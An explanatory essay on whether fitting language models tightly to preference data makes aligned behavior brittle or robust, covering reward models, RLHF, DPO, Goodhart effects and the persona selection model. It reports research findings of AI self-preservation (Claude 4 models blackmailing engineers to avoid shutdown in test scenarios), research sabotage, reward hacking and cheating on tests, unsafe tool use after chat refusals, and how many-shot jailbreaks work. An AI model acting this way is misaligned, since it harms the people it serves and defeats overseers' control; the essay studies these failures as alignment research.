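# Does fitting preference data tightly make aligned behavior more brittle or more robust?

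## How models are fitted to preference data, and what "tight" and "brittle" can mean

A large language model gets most of its abilities from learning to predict text, and a model with only this training continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base version of Llama 3.1 that receives the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name and then produces fragments of web pages. Developers therefore train such models further to act as developers and users intend, which is usually called alignment.

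Part of that further training uses preference data, or records of which of two answers to the same prompt people or other models judged better. Developers can fit a model to this data loosely or closely. Researchers disagree about whether a closer fit makes good behavior hold up better or worse in situations the data did not cover, partly because "tight" and "brittle" each have several meanings. These meanings are easier to tell apart once it is clear how the fitting works.

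### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. A person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. This comparison alone doesn't show whether they cared about the correct name, the caveat or the length.

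Comparisons are popular because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness no single correct text exists. They are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, reports that about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time (nine answers yield 36 comparisons), and that any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. Some comparisons involve no judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in the recipe for OLMo 3, an open model, in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every "better" answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every "worse" one.

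To learn from such choices, developers usually assume that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, two points 88%, and four points 98%. Only gaps count, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 7 does not mean that an answer is good. The formula also assumes that all answers can be ranked on one scale, but people's preferences do not always fit one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that some people prefer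 A to B, B to C and C to A, and that different raters want different things, which pairwise choices cannot separate.

A reward model is a model that learns these scores. Developers typically take a language model, remove its output layer and put in one that produces a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, they then train it to minimize

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

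where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all comparisons. If the model scores both answers alike, that comparison costs 0.69. If it puts the preferred answer two points ahead, the cost falls to 0.13, and if it puts it two points behind, the cost is 2.13. Training therefore pulls hardest on the comparisons that the model gets wrong.

### From a score to a changed model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, which doesn't change the language model's weights. The language model writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The result is in effect a new policy, which means a language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of the natural logarithm of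 how many times as likely each answer has become. KL divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and a value of one nat, the unit, means that answers have typically become about 2.7 times as likely.

For best-of-*n*, papers long gave the KL divergence as exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper limit. The limit is 0.64 nats for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The true figure can be far lower. For a model with two equally likely answers, it never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large *n* grows. They also showed that the reward model scores the chosen answer above a fresh one from the original model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 80% for the best of 4.

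Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds the improvement into the weights. The policy $\pi$ writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from it. A high $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point regardless of the reward model's scores, while as $\beta$ approaches zero the policy concentrates its probability on the few answers with the highest scores. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on only a limited range of answers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation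 to Emergence*, describes the difficulty as a moving target, because the harder developers optimize, the more the policy writes answers unlike those in the comparison data, where the reward model's scores are extrapolated.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any score $r$:

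$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference policy tilted toward high scores, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, both answers share the same $Z(x)$, and so it cancels. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, and let $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measure, on a log scale, how much likelier it makes an answer than the reference policy does. The gap in scores is then $\beta$ times the gap in $h$, and putting it into the reward-model loss yields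 the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The language model now serves as its own reward model, and training needs only the fixed set of comparisons. To predict an 88% preference, which is a reward gap of two points, the model must raise the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference, about sevenfold when $\beta = 1$ and nearly 500 million-fold when $\beta = 0.1$. The second factor is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of small ones. A low $\beta$ thus lets the policy move much further from the reference to fit the same data. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the ideal solution, not during the training that leads to it, and the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

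The alternative to preference training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect good answers and train the model to imitate them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to Lambert, SFT pushes the model toward one particular text, while preference training works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. In practice developers use both. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two openly documented recipes, run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference fitting is now commonly the middle stage of three, so whatever it instills has to persist through the reinforcement learning that follows.

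### What "tight" can mean

In its plainest sense, a "tight" fit means low loss on the comparisons, with the model ranking the pairs as the raters did, and by a wide margin. Low loss is a weaker guide to the quality of a model's answers than one might expect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO and two related methods. Among models of the same size, they found no clear relation between accuracy on the comparisons and the quality of what the models wrote.

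People also call a fit tight when the policy earns a high proxy reward, the score that training optimizes, at a large KL divergence from its starting point. In this sense, the policy is fitted to the reward model, which may itself match the raters only loosely. With enough optimization, the proxy reward can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimization, so KL divergence is a usable measure of optimization only within a single method.

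Tight fitting can also mean more training, either on more comparisons or for more steps, and the two can have different effects. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and treated its score (the gold reward) as the measure of true quality. Going over the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold reward at all, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A claim that "more training" helps or hurts is therefore hard to assess without knowing which of the two the experimenters increased.

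Finally, a fit can be tight because the training data closely resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this deliberately by generating tens of thousands of scenarios built like its own safety tests and training on responses that resisted the temptation to misbehave. This resemblance is independent of the other quantities. Two datasets of the same size, fitted to the same loss, can differ greatly in how closely they resemble the situations in which the model is later tested.

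### What "brittle" can mean

The mildest form of brittleness is doing badly on new prompts of a familiar kind. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by splitting their data by customer, so that the test prompts came only from customers who had contributed nothing to training. InstructGPT did well, with labelers preferring its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

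Another failure is poor transfer, where the behavior holds for the kind of task in the training data but lapses in another domain or when the model works as an agent, using tools to act. Weak persistence is a separate failure, where hostile prompts or later fine-tuning remove a behavior the model already has.

Claude 4 shows how a model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for it used chat data without tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, such data had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But when researchers placed the model in fictional scenarios with tools, a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. The researchers considered whether their training had accidentally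 rewarded this behavior, and concluded that the main cause was that the safety data didn't cover such situations, so the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. If they are right, the failure came from missing coverage and isn't evidence that the model was fitted too closely to the chat data.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured the same split request by request. It tested five open models on matched versions of each harmful request, once in plain chat and twice with tools, such as one for wire transfers or one for changing a student's grade. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat. When the requests it had refused were repeated with tools, it made an unsafe tool call in 52% of cases. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 76% and 23%. Command R had the lowest rate of unsafe calls, 10%, but this makes it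 look safer than it was, because it seldom called a tool, and whenever it called one on a harmful request, the call was unsafe.

One of the two tool versions also pressured the model with a jailbreak-style prompt (one designed to get around a model's refusals). This raised Qwen's rate to 66% but left the rates of Llama, Command R and Gemma about the same or slightly lower. For those three models, then, having tools weakened refusals and hostile wording weakened them no further, which is a good reason to treat transfer and persistence separately. However, Gupta and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary their training. They showed that refusals in chat often fail to carry over to actions, but not whether a tighter fit to preference data would widen or narrow that gap.

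Researchers have given three answers to this question. The first is that tighter fitting makes behavior brittle, because hard optimization exploits errors in the score and pushes the model toward outputs unlike any that raters compared. The second is that more alignment training makes behavior robust, because a model that has learned to behave well across many cases continues to do so in new ones. The third is that what the examples teach about why to behave well, or about the model's character, matters more than how closely the model fits them.

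## The case that tighter fitting makes behavior brittle

The argument that tight fitting makes behavior brittle starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when authorities try to use them for control. Training makes the reward model a target, so according to this argument, the harder developers optimize for it, the more they select for its mistakes.

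The harm this does depends on the kind of mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to cases where the relationship between the measure and the goal differs from the one people observed. Causal Goodhart can occur when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

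Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart effects to look much like regressional ones in their experiments, and they thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The case against tight preference fitting therefore rests mainly on noise and extreme regions.

### Ordinary error

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers, $V$, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's error, $X$, follows the same distribution and is independent of quality. The reward model outputs only the sum, $U = V + X$, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers.

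Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of any score on average. The highest-scoring of 10 answers scores about 2.18 and has a true quality of about 1.09. For 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. A perfect judge would have found answers with true qualities of 1.54 and 3.24, so the error removes about 29% of the gain at every *n*. But more selection still always improves true quality. Gao and colleagues likewise concluded, from a more general formula, that true quality would never fall as the score rose if independent normal noise were the only problem.

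Theorists disagree about how serious this kind of error is. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, since any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls it the easiest kind to overcome and recommends simply using Bayes' rule. Both are right about different things. Bayes' rule lets a developer predict that an answer scoring 4.58 is really worth about 2.29, so the developer isn't disappointed by the result. But the same answer still ranks first, because halving every score doesn't change their order. Bayes' rule could change the choice only if the developer knew that some scores were noisier than others.

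### Rare large errors

Now suppose the reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly. The remaining answer is of exactly average quality, but the model overrates it by ten points.

| Answers sampled | Normal error: average score | Normal error: true quality | Rare overrating: average score | Rare overrating: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.22 | 2.27 |
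| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.00 | near 0 |

With up to about 100 samples, the reward model that makes rare mistakes is clearly better. With 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that the batch contains at least one overrated answer, which is then almost always selected. With 10,000, the developer gets an answer of average quality with a score of ten.

An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal this problem. The reward model with rare errors ranks two random answers correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the one with normal error. A test set of 1,000 comparisons would contain about one pair that exposed the first model's flaw. A reward model can therefore fit comparisons very accurately and still fail completely under hard optimization, while one with a much looser fit can produce steady improvement.

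True quality falls only to the average here because the overrated answers are average. If they were harmful, quality would fall further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first outcome weak Goodhart, where over-optimizing is useless, and the second strong Goodhart, where it does damage. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how quickly discrepancies become rarer as they get larger.

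### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

The standard safeguard is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. If the scores of the reference policy's answers have such a distribution, with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a policy $\pi$ with

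$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] > M \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) < \epsilon$$

The proof works by making very high-scoring answers slightly less rare. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Producing scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 answers also adds about 15 points, with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require over 100 nats.

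If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't be much better than it, so the penalty doesn't rule out policies with enormous proxy reward and little improvement in true quality. This result doesn't require error and quality to be independent. But it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training is more likely to increase score and KL divergence together than to find one of these policies. They are more worried about training that limits KL divergence to a fixed amount, because the policy can then raise its score by making its exploits more extreme.

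When quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, by contrast, true quality grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that quality has no ceiling. In the formula from which DPO starts, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$. If $U$ is the sum of quality $V$ and an independent error $X$, this factor is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so the error doesn't interfere with the boost to quality.

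It matters a great deal here whether the error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but the reward model scores exceptional answers perfectly and is noisy about those within one point of average. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling answers. The paper gives zero as the limit of true quality as the score threshold rises. The limit should be one, because the best of the middling answers are the most likely to reach extreme scores, but either way quality stops growing however high the threshold is set.

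Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced their best find 1% of the time would have needed over 13 nats of KL divergence to gain about 0.02 points of reward, a very poor trade-off. A search of this kind can't rule out worse cases, and the models are old and small. Still, heavy tails don't seem to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that reward errors and true quality are dependent, so the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse.

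### Answers unlike those the judges compared

That dependence plausibly arises because the reward model has to extrapolate once the policy has moved away from the answers in the comparison data. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extrapolation can fail. The learned rule may be a simplification that was good enough for the original range, or the relationship itself may change outside that range, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was designed for. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline they measured to extrapolation. They suggested answer length as an example, since longer answers may be better across the training data without being better at every length.

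*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this step directly. The researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models were correct about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty. The training comparisons had determined how the reward models scored familiar answers, but their scores for other answers depended partly on the random seed.

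DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that DPO and RLHF both treat the fitted reward as exact. If two answers have almost equal estimated rewards, both methods favor the answer with the slightly higher estimate, even if that estimate is far less certain.

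Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take the argument to its limit. They consider an agent that understands its environment and chooses whatever plan scores highest on a fixed measure of outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $s$, set between what an agent achieves by pursuing an arbitrary goal and what an untrained one achieves by doing nothing much. To avoid catastrophe, they proved, the measure must carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

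$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D(s \,\|\, a)$$

Here $p$ is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over environments. The value $a$ is slightly above what an arbitrary goal yields, and $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $s$ and $a$. With $s = 0.5$, $a = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-9}$, the measure needs about 2.3 billion bits, and each preference comparison supplies at most one bit.

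The proof's weak point is its assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so that learning about one reveals nothing about similar ones. Reward models are built to infer the value of one outcome from the value of others like it. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the requirement remains huge, but to do so they assume that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. An assistant that can't produce one particular good answer can usually produce a similar one, so their theorem is poor evidence about ordinary preference training. Marklund and colleagues also prove that the right amount of optimization does better than none, even with a poorly informed measure.

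### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and pessimism

If the policy has left the region the judges covered, developers can have them compare the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and continue optimizing. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted curves that dividing a given amount of optimization into $k$ rounds should raise the final true reward in proportion to $\log k$, without changing the loss from ordinary noise. The calculation assumed that each new reward model would be as good as the last in its own region.

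Collecting more comparisons without following the policy seems to buy little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, modeled answers as having independent normal rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that with $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the gain can't exceed

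$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Raising $pM$ from 10,000 to 100,000 increases the useful KL budget from 9.9 to 12.2 nats and the maximum gain from about 4.4 to 4.9 standard deviations. Optimizing far beyond that budget adds no gain and risks overoptimization. The proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so these limits don't apply to fresh, targeted comparisons.

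Another remedy is pessimism, which means lowering an answer's score when that score is uncertain. If one answer has an estimated reward of 1.1, give or take 1, and another has 1.0, give or take 0.1, a pessimistic method picks the second. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this to best-of-*n* by choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes optimizing against the worst reward function still plausible given the data. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, such calculations account for the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons, but not for what the reward model's pretraining leaves out.

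Developers can also estimate uncertainty by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and seeing where they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Any of these would help considerably in the example of rare overrating if the reward models made different mistakes, but none would help if they all overrated the same answer. For example, if only one of five models overrates an answer by ten points, averaging reduces the error to two points, and the answer usually loses to the best accurately scored answer among 1,000, which scores about 3.2.

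Real ensembles fall between these extremes. In the summarization experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, answers picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Ensembles that shared a pretraining run reached 87.3%, and ensembles with separate runs reached 90%. But every member shared some faults. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with roughly 50% after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models had extrapolated in the same direction, so their agreement was not good evidence of quality.

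Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why. If $J$ judges have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance by 40%, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it by only 50%. No one can detect the shared error from the scores alone, because the scores would be the same if an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by that amount. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer.

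Afrin and Shihab had such evidence for a set of school mathematics problems. When they used the average score from five judges to choose among 32 attempts by a very weak model, the chosen answer was correct for 10% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than with single judges on average. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct attempt. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit in training on the same kind of problem. The reward curve was smoother with several evaluators, but accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising.

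Fresh comparisons can't remove every shared error either. If the judges prefer answers that only look right, training on more of their judgments makes the reward model reproduce that preference more accurately. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may develop the same blind spots.

### The premises the argument needs

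With an imperfect reward model, tight fitting is therefore harmful only if three more conditions hold. At high scores, the model's errors must grow faster than real quality, or grow at its expense. Optimization must go far enough to reach those errors. The remedies must also fail to correct them, either because the judges share the error or because new comparisons arrive too late. Extrapolation makes all of this plausible in preference training, but how soon it happens has to be measured.

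Even if those premises hold, the argument applies only to fitting the policy tightly to a score. It isn't a reason to avoid a reward model that better matches what people want, or evidence that low loss on the comparisons is harmful in itself. It also applies mainly to answers to the kinds of prompts used in training. To conclude that the model will misbehave in a new domain or under hostile prompts, we must also assume that what it learned by exploiting the score carries over to those situations.

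## The case that more alignment training makes behavior robust

The opposite view also depends on generalization, in this case of good character. Its proponents think a few general traits produce much of a language model's behavior, so rewarding honesty in medicine, law and engineering would strengthen a single disposition to be honest that also applies in settings outside training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, support this view with experiments at OpenAI. They rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and saw gains well outside the training domains. They suggest that a model's character can be more or less deeply entrenched, and that reinforcement learning may entrench a good one.

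"More training" here mostly means rewarding the same traits in more kinds of situations, not reaching a lower loss on a fixed set of comparisons, so this view and the Goodhart argument can both be right.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a mechanism that would support this view, though they do not claim the idea is original. Predicting text about people requires some model of what those people believe and want. In one of their examples, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that has only been pretrained continues a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. Pretraining thus teaches the model many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots.

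Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in a chat. In its formal statement, *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters likely to give the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ gain weight, and others lose it. In symbols, for training data $D$:

$$P(\text{character} \mid D) \;\propto\; P(\text{character}) \prod_{(x,y)\in D} P(y \mid x, \text{character})$$

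Suppose pretraining leaves two candidate characters. One tells the truth 99% of the time on every subject. The other tells the truth 99% of the time about medicine but only 60% of the time elsewhere. Training on a thousand honest medical answers doesn't change the odds between them, because both characters predict those answers equally well. How the model behaves on other subjects then depends on which character pretraining made more plausible. Training on twenty honest answers about other subjects multiplies the odds in favor of the first character by more than 22,000, so broad training can make the model honest across subjects even if pretraining favored the second character.

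To predict the effect of a training example, developers should therefore ask what sort of person would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code should make the Assistant behave worse in general. Researchers have observed this effect and call it emergent misalignment. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the Assistant is only following instructions, and the broad effect disappears. Training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. Marks and colleagues also predict that a model trained to say it doesn't know its confidential instructions, when it does, will become more willing to lie. Training it to say that it can't share them should avoid this.

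*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that represent personas before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during harmful fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

Traits can even show up outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, Claude would solve a dice problem, and if it landed tails, Claude would write a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many such pairs of tasks, the version with only pretraining typically split about evenly between the two outcomes.

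In the persona selection model, fine-tuning leaves a distribution over characters that the conversation can still shift, so good behavior can fail. Marks and colleagues use this to explain one kind of jailbreak, in which a prompt full of examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests gives the model overwhelming evidence that the Assistant obeys them. They also think that describing fine-tuning literally as Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong, since models learn some new things at that stage.

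A reader objected online that the theory explains results only after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are merely untrained, so if models fine-tuned on it had stayed well behaved, the theory's supporters could have counted that as a success too. An author replied that the code looked sabotaged, estimating that about a sixth of the examples gave everyone full access to a file for no reason. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to dismiss. In any case, the theory is much better at predicting which way behavior will move than how far, and robustness depends on how far.

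### One disposition or many rules

Marks and colleagues argue that a network learns a general trait, even when local rules would fit the same data, because learning the trait takes less change. After pretraining, a model can already simulate agents pursuing goals in many circumstances, and nearly everything fine-tuning rewards is something a helpful, knowledgeable person might say, so fine-tuning can adjust an existing character instead of building new machinery. The authors compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different animals. They expect the argument to weaken if developers scale up fine-tuning enough to build new abilities from scratch, although they saw no sign of this during 2025.

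*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when models were fine-tuned on one domain, persona behavior in other domains rose in step with behavior in the training domain. For each pair of domains, the slope was about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. Regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, generally couldn't limit the spread without also limiting what the model learned. If good traits follow the same pattern, fitting good examples more closely should produce more good behavior elsewhere. But the paper focuses mainly on undesirable traits. It also reports that training only the last three layers can teach the behavior without the unsafe transfer, so a model can fit narrow data well without changing its wider character.

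The setting in which a model learns a habit also affects how widely the habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), to teach four habits: mentioning goblins, flattering users, cheating on coding tests and reasoning briefly. The closer the training prompt kept a model to its default persona, the more the habit tended to spread to other prompts. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

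Zhao and colleagues also showed that instructions can fail to fully override a model's default behavior. An instruction to comply with harmful requests raised the original Qwen model's acceptance rate from zero to 76%. After they had trained the model to accept every such request, an instruction to refuse lowered the rate only to 26%. Developers do much of their alignment training under the default persona, so the behavior they teach there, including any cheating they accidentally reward, should generalize and resist contrary instructions.

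It is less clear whether good values form one disposition. *may research note*, an online account of experiments with small models, is useful here because the training used preference data. The researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of OLMo 2 7B on each of nine prohibitions, including ones on white lies, stereotypes and exploiting users' psychological weaknesses. They then tested every copy on all nine.

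The pattern of side effects was fairly repeatable, with a correlation of about 0.8 between runs on different samples of the data. Similarity between the model's internal representations of two values only loosely predicted how far training on one would shift the other, with a correlation of 0.32. Predictions based on training a second model did better, at about 0.63. In a larger set of 20 values, duties to do good formed one cluster and duties to avoid harm formed another. The values look more like several related dispositions than a single one, so training on a few can't be relied on to strengthen the rest.

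### Fewer situations left to habit

Broader alignment training leaves fewer gaps where a model has to fall back on what it learned elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues blame Claude 4's blackmail on habits from pretraining. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test about sabotaging research when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which suggests that its good behavior was partly tied to that one character. The argument for broader training would hold even if models learned only local rules and no persona.

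This supports training on a wider range of situations, but not simply on more data. Another million ordinary chats may do little for a model that will manage a company's email. Breadth also has a limit. If raters reward only what they can check, a character that is honest only when someone can check would fit the checked answers as well as one that is always honest, so more training of that kind will never separate the two.

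Developers can also try to improve the habits themselves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models behaved better after pretraining on extra text about well-behaved AIs. But this did not make their good behavior more persistent. All four models in the study, with or without the extra text, became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

### If bad behavior spreads, should good behavior spread too?

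People who hold this view often argue from emergent misalignment. If training on a few thousand bad examples in one domain can make a model behave worse in general, then training on good examples in one domain should make it behave better in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the wider gains from training on health conversations "analogous" to the wider harm from training on bad health data.

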